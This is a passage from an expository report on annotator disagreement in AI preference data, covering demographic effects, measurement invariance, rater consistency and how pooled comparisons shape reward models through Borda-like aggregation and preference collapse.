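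A broad label can also hide differences within a group. Raters from the region that the dataset calls the Sinosphere, China and its cultural neighbors, had a ratio of almost exactly 1. Among them, people over 50 had an internal agreement of 0.137, compared with 0.033 for those aged 30 to 50. The most striking ratio for a single characteristic, 2.17, was for raters who were neither men nor women. This group had only 41 raters, and the paper's text and table differ on whether the result remains significant after correction.

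North American raters agree with each other more than with raters from elsewhere, but their internal agreement is still very low, at 0.143, and far from showing a shared standard.

### How much of the disagreement a label explains

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the disagreement about the same text each characteristic explains, using the two datasets above and POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated by Americans. No single characteristic explained more than 1.7 percent of the variation in the safety data, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN or 6.2 percent in the international data. Two raters agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time overall, and the rate for pairs from the same group was within 3.1 percentage points of the rate for pairs from different groups.

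These small figures understate how far apart groups' averages can be. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another find a comment offensive. Two members of the same group agree 52 percent of the time, and two people from different groups agree 48 percent of the time. This 4-point gap is the square of the difference between the groups (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). By the same arithmetic, a gap of 3.1 points corresponds to a typical difference of about 18 points in how often two equally large groups call a text offensive. A difference of that size could change the majority verdict on many texts.

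As with the national averages, a developer could still learn little from it about any one person. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to averaging, which reduces the effect of personal quirks but leaves any difference between the groups.

Their experiments with language models fit this explanation. Trained models predicted individual ratings no better when they received the rater's demographic profile. But the models' squared error in predicting what share of all raters would find a text offensive fell from 0.120 to 0.075 when they received the profile and also reasoned about it. Part of that improvement may have little to do with demographics, because a model that sees only the text gives the same yes or no for every rater, so its predicted share is always 0 or 100 percent. Any information that makes its answers vary could reduce the error. A test with shuffled profiles would show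 how much of the improvement depends on having the correct profiles.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups. William Robinson made it famous in 1950 using 1930 US census data. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate (0.12). Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were unusually literate.

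The same thing can happen with annotators. Suppose 100 raters from each of two countries say whether a joke offends them.

| | Religious raters offended | Secular raters offended | All offended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 48 of 80 (60 percent) | 16 of 20 (80 percent) | 64 of 100 |
| Country B | 4 of 20 (20 percent) | 32 of 80 (40 percent) | 36 of 100 |
| Both | 52 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

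In both countries, religious people are less easily offended than their secular neighbors. But people in the more religious country take more offense overall, so a developer who has only the national totals might conclude that religious people are more easily offended. A developer who used that pattern to serve religious users in country B would adjust in the wrong direction. Pooling everyone makes it look as if religion hardly matters.

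### Does a rater's group help to predict their ratings?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership improves predictions about individuals. They took 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans and trained a model with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly assigned raters to groups of the same sizes.

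The model predicted ratings no better with real groups than with random ones. Its predictions of women's ratings, for example, scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. None of the differences was significant. The groups may still differ in their average ratings, because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, and knowing their gender may not have improved its predictions further. The comments also covered toxicity in general, and the researchers would expect real groups to help more with comments about those groups.

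In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings of five qualities, including politeness and safety. Including each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions of how the same people would rate new texts. It added almost nothing to predictions for people the model had never seen, for whom a label should be most useful.

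The researchers found that the improvement came mainly from raters whose combination of characteristics was unique. If only one person in the pool is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that profile identifies her, and the model learns her rating habits. Profiles shared by many raters gave no consistent gain. A developer who tests a "demographic" model only on annotators whose ratings were in the training data could wrongly conclude that it has learned how groups rate, when it has only learned the habits of individuals.

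Statistical analyses of the ratings themselves can make a similar mistake if they treat one person's many ratings as independent. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, accounted for how strict each annotator was in general and found that no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own, either in POPQUORN or in a larger hate speech dataset. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN that did not account for this had found demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues' method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects toward zero, so it may have missed modest ones. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also found no significant effect of gender on labels for tweets after accounting for differences between annotators and between tweets.

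Some effects depended on combinations of factors. In POPQUORN, the presence of hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In the hate speech data, ratings fell with age among conservatives and rose with age among liberals. Opposite effects like these can cancel out, so that age seems irrelevant when a developer examines it alone.

Some of these patterns will not recur with new raters. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of the international offensiveness data into two similar groups, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. One effect in the hate speech data, involving Hindu annotators, seemed to occur because those annotators happened to receive more comments with slang and misspellings.

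Demographic labels can still help in some conditions. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. Demographic information helped most when annotators had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. It also helped more with more training data. In one favorable case, it raised accuracy from 64.7 to 66.0, where guessing would score 50. This gain was small but real, since shuffled demographics lowered accuracy to 64.5. In another case, accuracy was 92.3 with or without the information.

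More detailed labels are not necessarily more informative. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) gave five language models every possible combination of the characteristics recorded in five datasets and asked them to rate texts as such a person would. When the information helped at all, the models usually matched the human ratings best with one to three characteristics, and the full profile was never best. The characteristics that best predicted differences between human raters did not reliably help the models. These results measure how well models imitate people, so they don't show that the remaining characteristics have no effect on human judgments.

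### Country compared with fifteen other characteristics

The best evidence that nationality explains people's answers comes from a survey of values rather than from annotation data. Wightman and colleagues used answers to questions about values and opinions from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the same questions to ten language models and scored how close each person's answers were to each model's.

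A person's country explained between 7.3 and 27.8 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was at least about as much as 15 other characteristics explained together, including age, education, income and religion. Together with country, they explained between 27.8 and 42.8 percent. Reweighting the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of people barely reduced the differences between countries. Swedes and Bulgarians therefore don't differ merely because one country has more graduates or more religious people, at least as far as the survey measured such things.

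This supports the reply that a country can be a shared cause, but it doesn't measure how much people from the same country agree. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 are equally close to it. Each score also averages dozens of answers, which removes much of the noise in any single answer, so these percentages should be higher than those for individual ratings of a text.

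The choice of questions also mattered. For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 questions about personal values, such as how much respondents resembled a described person, than on the broader set. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader set, which includes opinions on practical issues, may partly reflect each country's politics and media. A developer could correctly find large national differences about immigration or same-sex couples and small ones about kindness.

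### When a group difference is large enough to detect

For general judgments of safety or offensiveness, a developer should expect any single demographic label to explain a few percent of the disagreement about a text. Region seems likely to explain more than gender. The effect of age is hard to predict because it can depend on politics, region and the words in the text. Larger differences are most likely when the content is about the group itself or a contested political question, but a developer needs to test for them in its own data.

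Smaller differences between groups take more raters to detect. The table covers the case where one group's approval rate is as far above 50 percent as the other's is below it, and the test detects a real difference four times out of five.

| Difference in approval of one reply | Raters needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 97 |
| 40 points | about 24 |

Most annotation projects have far fewer raters per reply, so they must look for differences across many replies of one kind. Suppose women aged 30 to 45 approve of warm replies at a rate 10 percentage points higher than other raters do, and individuals in both groups typically differ from their group's average by 20 points. To reliably detect the difference, the developer needs about 63 people in each group, however many replies each person judges. If the difference is only 5 points, the developer needs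 about 250 in each group. With nine people in one group and 95 in the other, as with the White men in the safety data, the developer could reliably detect only differences of around 20 points or more.

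## Checking that raters understand the question alike and answer consistently

A difference between two groups' ratings is evidence about their values only if both groups understood the question the same way and each rater's answers are stable enough to express a view. Agreement indices can't establish either condition because they are calculated only from the numbers people chose.

### Same question, different scale or meaning

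One of Chan's two warnings about comparing groups' answers is that people may use the scale differently, which he calls a beta change. Suppose raters in one country use all of a five-point scale, while raters in another make the same distinctions within half the range. If the first country's ratings have a variance of 1.2, the second's will have one of 0.3. Their r_wg values will be 0.40 and 0.85, so the second country will look far more united although its people differ just as much.

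His other warning is that the question may mean something different to one of the groups, which he calls a gamma change. In his example, a survey question measures the climate for safety in one group and respect for authority in another. Similarly, one annotator might read "harmful" as "dangerous" while another reads it as "disrespectful". The first would rate polite but mistaken advice about mixing cleaning products as more harmful than a rude but accurate answer, and the second would do the opposite, so the average of their scores wouldn't measure either danger or disrespect.

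"Harmful" also leaves open who might be harmed. *Just a strange pic* (2025) describes a study in which raters of AI-generated images judged harm to themselves and harm to others separately. They rated harm to others higher, but the gap was smaller among women than among men, and larger among White raters than among other raters. If raters were asked a single question about harm, part of a difference between men's and women's ratings could come from whom each rater had in mind.

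Differences in how people use a scale are just as hard to detect with one question. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings, annotators who had seen more toxic content online gave higher ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. These groups may perceive different amounts of harm, or attach different numbers to the same amount. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) compares groups by how closely their ratings follow the severity of a violation, as judged by experts or by the other raters. This can reveal when a group gives mild and severe cases nearly the same score. But the researchers caution that the other raters may not see severity as historically marginalized groups do, so a poor match doesn't prove that a group is using the scale badly.

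### Three steps of measurement invariance

Psychologists test for both problems by asking several questions about one quality. For a reply's harmfulness, a developer might ask whether it could lead to injury, whether it would humiliate someone, and whether it would be bad for a child to read. The usual model for each question is

answer = intercept + loading × perceived harm + error

A rater who perceives average harm has a value of 0 for perceived harm. The intercept is the answer we expect from that rater, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises when perceived harm rises by one unit. Measurement invariance means that the intercept and loading are the same in every group. Researchers test it in steps, adding a restriction each time and checking whether the model still fits the data.

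| Step | What must be the same in both groups | What the developer may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which quality | Nothing yet, but the later steps make sense |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the quality is related to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts | The groups' average levels of the quality |

If answers to the humiliation question correlate with answers about politeness in one country and with answers about injury in another, the structure differs and the developer should stop there. When the structure is the same, loadings can still differ. If one more unit of perceived harm raises answers about humiliation by 0.8 points in country A but only 0.2 in country B, those answers are a good indicator of perceived harm in A and a poor one in B. If the loadings are equal, the developer can compare, for instance, how strongly perceived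 harm predicts a wish to block replies in each country.

Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. With a loading of 0.8 in both countries and intercepts of 3.4 in A and 4.0 in B, raters who perceive one unit more harm than average will answer 4.2 in A and 4.8 in B. A developer would see a gap of 0.6 points even though the raters perceive the same harm. Pooling raw scores also requires equal intercepts, because it treats a 4 from one country as equal to a 4 from the other.

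A fourth step, which researchers seldom take, is to test whether the errors are equally large across groups. This matters when comparing the groups' r_wg values, because noisier answers lower r_wg even when opinions are equally close.

Researchers disagree about how to decide whether a model has failed. A chi-square test checks whether the added restriction makes the fit significantly worse, but *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* notes that the result is likely to be significant in any large sample. Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when a model fits well, and accept a restriction if it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses this rule but acknowledges that there is no consensus on the best index or cutoff.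 Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects that researchers often fail to test the first, least restricted model properly, which undermines every later step.

If the test fails for only some questions, researchers can still make the comparison by letting those questions differ and relying on the rest. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites advice that two questions with equal intercepts can be enough for each quality being measured.

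### When employees agree but may not mean the same thing

Two employees can both call their company fair, one because managers explain decisions fully and the other because managers deliver them kindly. Beus, Jarrett and colleagues (2012) use this example in *Perceptual equivalence of psychological climates within groups* to argue that people who give the same rating may not mean the same thing by it. They tested the idea in a multinational chemical company that had grown through mergers and acquisitions. In November 2007 the company sent a safety survey to 20,260 people and received 8,658 usable responses from 82 sites in 19 countries. Twelve of the questions measured safety climate.

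The researchers grouped people by two characteristics that might have led them to learn different ideas of safety, which were how they had come to the company (through an acquired firm, through a merger, by direct hiring, or as contractors) and whether they were front-line employees or supervisors. They ran 12 analyses, some across the company and some within a single site or background.

Beus and colleagues judged that the agreement indices supported pooling in all 12 cases. The multi-question r_wg(J) was between 0.93 and 0.97, and they considered every ICC(1) low enough to suggest that the subgroups did not differ much. But requiring equal loadings made the model fit significantly worse in eight cases, and they concluded that pooling would have been appropriate in only a third.

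This is good evidence that agreement and invariance are separate, but the count of eight probably exaggerates the problem. Five of the eight failures were in samples of 1,434 to 8,452 people, where the chi-square test detects tiny differences, and in those the CFI fell by 0.004 or less. It fell by more than 0.01 at only three individual sites. At those sites, even the model without equal loadings had a CFI between 0.855 and 0.879, below the common minimum of 0.90, so the twelve questions may not have measured a single quality there. Hayduk describes this kind of problem.

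The agreement was also weaker than it looks. With 12 questions, an r_wg(J) of 0.95 corresponds to about 0.61 per question. Among people from the acquired firm, position accounted for 17 percent of the variance, more than a medium effect by the usual benchmarks. Beus and colleagues did not test intercepts, so their results can't show whether supervisors and front-line employees who saw the same level of safety would have given the same score.

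People who face the same situation can also rate it differently because of their individual habits of answering. Schmidt and colleagues examined ratings of five team qualities by 20,183 people in 4,313 teams and divided the variation within teams into three sources: some people tend to agree with any statement, some see everything about their team favorably, and some have a particular view of one quality. Ratings of more observable matters, such as whether roles were clear and whether the team monitored its progress, depended less on who was answering. Members disagreed more about conflict in their relationships, perhaps because a quarrel may involve only two people.

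Schmidt and colleagues also followed 3,720 people in 731 teams over time, and agreement about conflict fell. Working together therefore doesn't guarantee that people will come to agree on everything. By analogy, annotators may agree more readily on whether a reply states a dosage than on whether it sounds cold. A developer can't assume that longer experience on the project will increase agreement about coldness.

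### Separating noise from stable disagreement

To find out how much of a disagreement is noise, a developer has to ask the same people the same question again. Suppose 30 raters score 50 replies from 1 to 7, then score them again some days later. Within one session, different raters' scores for the same reply have an average variance of 1.5. The change in a rater's score between sessions has a variance of 1.0. Each change combines the noise from two answers, so the noise in one answer has a variance of 0.5. The remaining 1.0 of the original 1.5 is stable disagreement between raters.

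Each rater's average over all 50 replies then shows how strict that person is in general. If these averages have a variance of about 0.4, the breakdown is:

| Source of differences between raters | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General strictness or generosity | 0.4 | 27 percent |
| Stable reactions to particular replies | 0.6 | 40 percent |
| Noise from one session to the next | 0.5 | 33 percent |

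Raters' stable reactions to particular replies are the most likely to reflect differences in values, but they could also come from a rater who consistently misreads the question. Raters who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are, which lowers the noise estimate, while sincere changes of mind are counted as noise and raise it.

Repeats are even more useful for pairwise choices, where a 50–50 vote can conceal very different pools.

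| Pool | How often raters contradict themselves | How often two raters disagree | Share of disagreement due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50 percent | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Half choose the warm reply 90 percent of the time, half 10 percent | 18 percent | 50 percent | 36 percent |
| Half always choose the warm reply, half always the blunt one | 0 percent | 50 percent | 0 percent |

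The last column is the second divided by the third. A developer with a large pool can calculate it from average rates over many comparisons if raters' lapses are independent.

Few researchers collect data on whether annotators give the same answers on a second occasion. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found such data reported in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology.

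The projects that do measure consistency have found very different levels. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. But agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.329 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.606 for similarity of form. Annotators may therefore have had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. However, the consistency test was lenient, since someone who wavered between 3 and 4 would always pass it.

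*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their original scores had barely correlated with each other, but their new scores correlated at 0.678. That was higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and old scores. Much of the original disagreement was therefore not stable. The annotators may also have understood the scale better the second time, in which case the second round measured something slightly different from the first.

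Raters also answer less consistently when their preference is slight. In the repeated comparisons from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters preferred the same reply again in 17 of the 29 cases (59 percent) where their first preference had been slight, and in 74 percent of the other 46 cases. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test models.

Low consistency can reflect a real but weak preference. Someone who chooses the warm reply 75 percent of the time will give the same answer twice only 62.5 percent of the time.

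### Do annotators have the preferences they report?

People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators do this too, and that developers should find out whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort answers into four categories, which they illustrate by hand-coding 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale.

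| Category | Example of repeated scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: a fault in the task or its execution | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
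| Genuine preference, though not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57 percent of these inconsistent cases, not of all annotations. The coding also depended heavily on what content the researchers thought people could have preferences about. They coded all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. But an annotator might score the same greeting differently depending on which other replies appeared beside it.

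A wider search found that ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of 683 closely matching pairs from PRISM and in 36 percent of 673 looser matches from PluriHarms. On the three of seven PluriHarms prompt pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But it is debatable whether at least one pair is equivalent, because one prompt asks which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and the other asks where its current chief executive studied.

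Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the pooled ratings toward permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strictness. The researchers say it is unknown whether filtering produces better reward models.

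Inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that these annotators were not just careless. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions have limits. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both answer consistently. Detecting this difference in interpretation requires invariance tests or interviews about how raters understood the question.

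### Choosing between two acceptable replies

A forced choice can make two raters appear to disagree when both would accept either reply. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. One reply could give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Two raters who accept both answers might still choose different ones.

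Forced choices between two acceptable replies could account for a lot of recorded disagreement. If two raters accept both replies on half of all comparisons and each pick one at random, they will disagree on a quarter of all comparisons even if they share every judgment about what is acceptable. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on about 27 percent, but nobody recorded which replies they would have accepted.

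Chua and colleagues' raters accepted more than one of the three replies in 225 of 321 cases, or 70 percent. They never had to choose a single reply, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed if they had. A rater who accepts two replies may also strongly prefer one of them, and a developer deciding which reply to make more likely may need to know that preference.

Asking raters which replies are acceptable brings back differences in strictness. The average number of replies accepted per prompt ranged from 1.33 for one rater to 2.69 for another. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how AI systems should use remembered preferences, two annotators chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in 62 percent of 400 situations. This measure is strict because disagreement on one reply counts as a mismatch. Raters who agreed on 89 percent of individual replies would agree on all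 four replies in a situation about 63 percent of the time.

A developer can ask both questions, first whether each reply is acceptable and then which is better. If two raters choose differently but accept both replies, either reply would satisfy them. If each rejects the other's choice, they have a conflict that neither reply can resolve.

### Which checks work on pairwise data

Comparisons remove differences in annotators' general strictness, but they may also produce more agreement than ratings for other reasons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, at least four of five annotators agreed on 65.6 percent of 612 pairs of images when they compared the images directly. Inferring choices from the same annotators' ratings also removes differences in strictness, but the figure was then 52.7 percent. An annotator can give two images the same rating, which leaves no choice to infer.

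The disadvantage is that a developer can't study what the comparisons have removed.

| What the developer wants to check | Are ordinary pairwise choices enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether raters repeat their choices | Yes | The same pairs shown to the same people later |
| Whether position affects choices | Yes | The same pairs with the replies swapped |
| Whether wording affects choices | Yes | Equivalent versions of the prompt or question |
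| Whether groups use a scale differently | No | Ratings on several questions, or replies of known severity |
| Whether questions have the same structure and loadings | No | Several questions about each quality |
| Whether raters would accept both replies | No | A separate judgment of each reply |

Pairwise data can still partly test whether raters understand the question alike, if the developer chooses pairs for that purpose. For example, raters could see 50 pairs in which one reply is dangerous but polite and the other is rude but safe. Suppose raters in country A call the dangerous reply more harmful 90 percent of the time, and raters in country B do so 55 percent of the time. The developer can then ask both groups which reply in each pair is more dangerous and which is more disrespectful. If raters in both countries give the same answers to these narrower questions, they see the replies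 alike but differ over what "harmful" covers.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers fix the question when raters interpret it differently, and consider personalization when raters' values differ. These causes are hard to separate here, because a person who counts humiliation as a serious harm may be expressing a value rather than misreading a word. The developer could define "harmful" as "likely to cause physical injury" and ask again. If the gap between countries closes, their raters agree about danger. The developer could then ask which reply is worse overall. A gap on that question would be better evidence that raters in these countries weigh danger and disrespect differently.

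## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

When organizational climate researchers average a firm's survey answers, they normally just report the mean as a description of the firm. A developer uses annotators' choices to score replies that no annotator has seen, then trains the chatbot to write whatever scores highest. Climate researchers do neither, so their checks can't show what happens to raters' opinions when a developer extrapolates from them and maximizes the resulting score.

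In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward model must generalize from judged replies to new ones, from the collected prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population. A survey researcher usually faces only the last problem. Training can make the first problem worse because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the trained chatbot may write replies unlike any the reward model was fitted to.

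Training toward the highest score also changes the effect of random error, because it favors replies that the reward model overrates by chance. Suppose 100 replies are equally good, and the reward model's scores for them contain independent errors of typically 0.5 points. The errors mostly cancel in the average of the 100 scores, which will be almost exactly right, but the highest-scoring reply will be overrated by about 1.25 points on average.

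### From votes to scores

Developers usually fit the reward with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero means an even chance. To fit the scores, the developer minimizes the sum of this penalty over all the comparisons:

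ln(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The penalty is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen reply is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the warm reply to the panicking user and 40 prefer the blunt one. Raising the warm reply's score relative to the blunt one's lowers the penalty on 60 comparisons and raises it on 40. The total penalty is smallest when the model predicts a 60 percent chance that a rater prefers the warm reply, which requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the raters are unanimous, a larger gap always fits better, so developers need some way to keep scores from growing without limit.

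With only one judge per pair, the model learns a gap of 0.41 by treating many pairs of warm and blunt replies as similar to one another. If it memorized each vote, it would give large gaps, some favoring the warm reply and others the blunt one.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98 percent

In the last stage of training, the developer rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalizes it for departing from the starting model, the version that existed before this stage. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved. The best possible solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

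(starting probability) × e^(r/β)

(Some papers, including the survey by Halpern and colleagues, use β for the reciprocal.) Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows which way training pushes the chatbot. The table covers two replies that start out equally likely.

| Raters preferring the majority's reply | Reward gap | How often the chatbot gives it, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
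|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 0.04 | 51 percent | 52 percent | 60 percent |
| 55 percent | 0.20 | 55 percent | 60 percent | 88 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.41 | 60 percent | 69 percent | 98 percent |
| 70 percent | 0.85 | 70 percent | 84 percent | over 99.9 percent |

A 60–40 split has an r_wg of 0.04, which falls below every agreement cutoff. Yet with β at 0.1, the chatbot behaves almost as if the raters had been unanimous. The developer sets β, and the raters' answers don't determine it. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the majority's reply 10 percent of the time, training would raise this to 14 percent with β at 1 and to about 86 percent with β at 0.1.

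Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse, but it isn't always a fault. If the raters were judging a dosage, nobody would want the chatbot to give the minority's answer 40 percent of the time. Coyne thinks reducing votes to a majority verdict can be defensible when the question is factual or when the annotators are extending the designers' judgment.

For matters of taste, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, suggest that when three of five people prefer one reply, a fairer chatbot would give it 60 percent of the time. But if users resemble the raters, a chatbot that matches the split gives users the reply they prefer only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one that always gives the majority's reply. The case for matching is that under majority rule, a user who likes bluntness may lose on every question of tone.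 Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when there are many votes and they win some of them.

### Why the majority's favorite can come second

With three or more replies, the reply most raters prefer may not get the highest pooled reward. Suppose reply A is long, B is medium-length and C is very short. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The developer compares all three pairs equally often.

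| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent | 1.24 |
| B | 40 percent | – | 100 percent | 70 percent | 1.55 |
| C | 40 percent | 0 percent | – | 20 percent | 0 |

Raters prefer A to each rival by 60 to 40, but the fitted reward model gives B the highest reward. It predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, though only 40 percent do. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot would give B about 95 percent of the time.

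The average in the table is called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs that the developer picks uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

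This is because, at the best fit, each reply's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. If B's average prediction were below 70 percent, raising B's score a little would improve the fit. Here the model predicts that B wins 58 percent of the time against A and 82 percent against C, an average of 70. For A the predictions are 42 and 78 percent, an average of 60. A reply with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores must follow the order of the averages. The survey by Halpern and colleagues traces this equality to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

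*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the example in which five people rank colors. Three of them rank blue first and red second, but the pooled reward favors red because the other two rank blue last. The paper considers this counterintuitive, though it can also be a sensible compromise. In the reply example, nobody ranks the medium reply last, while 40 percent of raters rank the long one last.

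Critics of Borda's rule object that it favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. That is plausible, but the Borda result alone doesn't show how much of the blandness comes from pooling.

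### The choice of replies to compare

If the developer had never shown raters the very short reply, A would have come first, even though everyone's opinion of A and B would be the same. A near-copy of B might have the same effect as the very short reply. Suppose A is warm, B is blunt, and C is a copy of B with a careless spelling mistake. People who like warmth rank them A, B, C, and people who like bluntness rank them B, C, A. With the same 60–40 split, the figures are the same as before and B wins. B wins here because the developer included a slightly worse copy of it, not because it is a compromise, and the votes alone wouldn't distinguish this case from the previous one.

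Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. They are common in preference data because language models often phrase the same answer in many ways.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer compares each pair of replies. In both examples, B comes first only if the developer compares B with C more than a third as often as it makes each of the other two comparisons. Developers often have the chatbot write both replies, so how often it writes each reply determines these frequencies. If it writes B and C equally often, A comes first only when it already writes A more than 60 percent of the time. Two developers who hire the same raters but start from different chatbots could therefore get opposite rankings of A and B.

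The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a partial remedy, which gives a reply less weight in the fitting when many other replies are similar to it. The developer has to decide what counts as similar, and the method's guarantee depends on preferences changing only gradually as replies become less alike. If B and C each had half of A's weight, B would still narrowly come first, because every rater notices the spelling mistake.

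These effects support the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) that a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors optimizes "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Recruiting a representative sample of annotators would solve the sampling problem but would not change the aggregation rule.

### When one formula has to score everything

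The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each reply independently. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every reply, which lets it score new ones. Improving the fit on some comparisons can therefore make the fit worse on others.

If a reward model can measure only warmth and warmer replies win most comparisons, it will score a warm reply with a dangerous dosage above a blunt reply with a safe one, even if every rater prefers the blunt reply. Borda's rule itself never ranks a reply above one that every rater prefers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied less limited models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proved that with Bradley-Terry fitting and many similar methods, the fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common, and large reward models are much more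 flexible than the models it covers.

A reward model that gives each reply a single score cannot fit circular preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. To fit all three results, the model would have to score A higher than B by ln 2, or 0.69, and score B above C and C above A by the same amount. That is impossible, because A would have to score 2.08 points more than itself. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair when the actual split is two to one.

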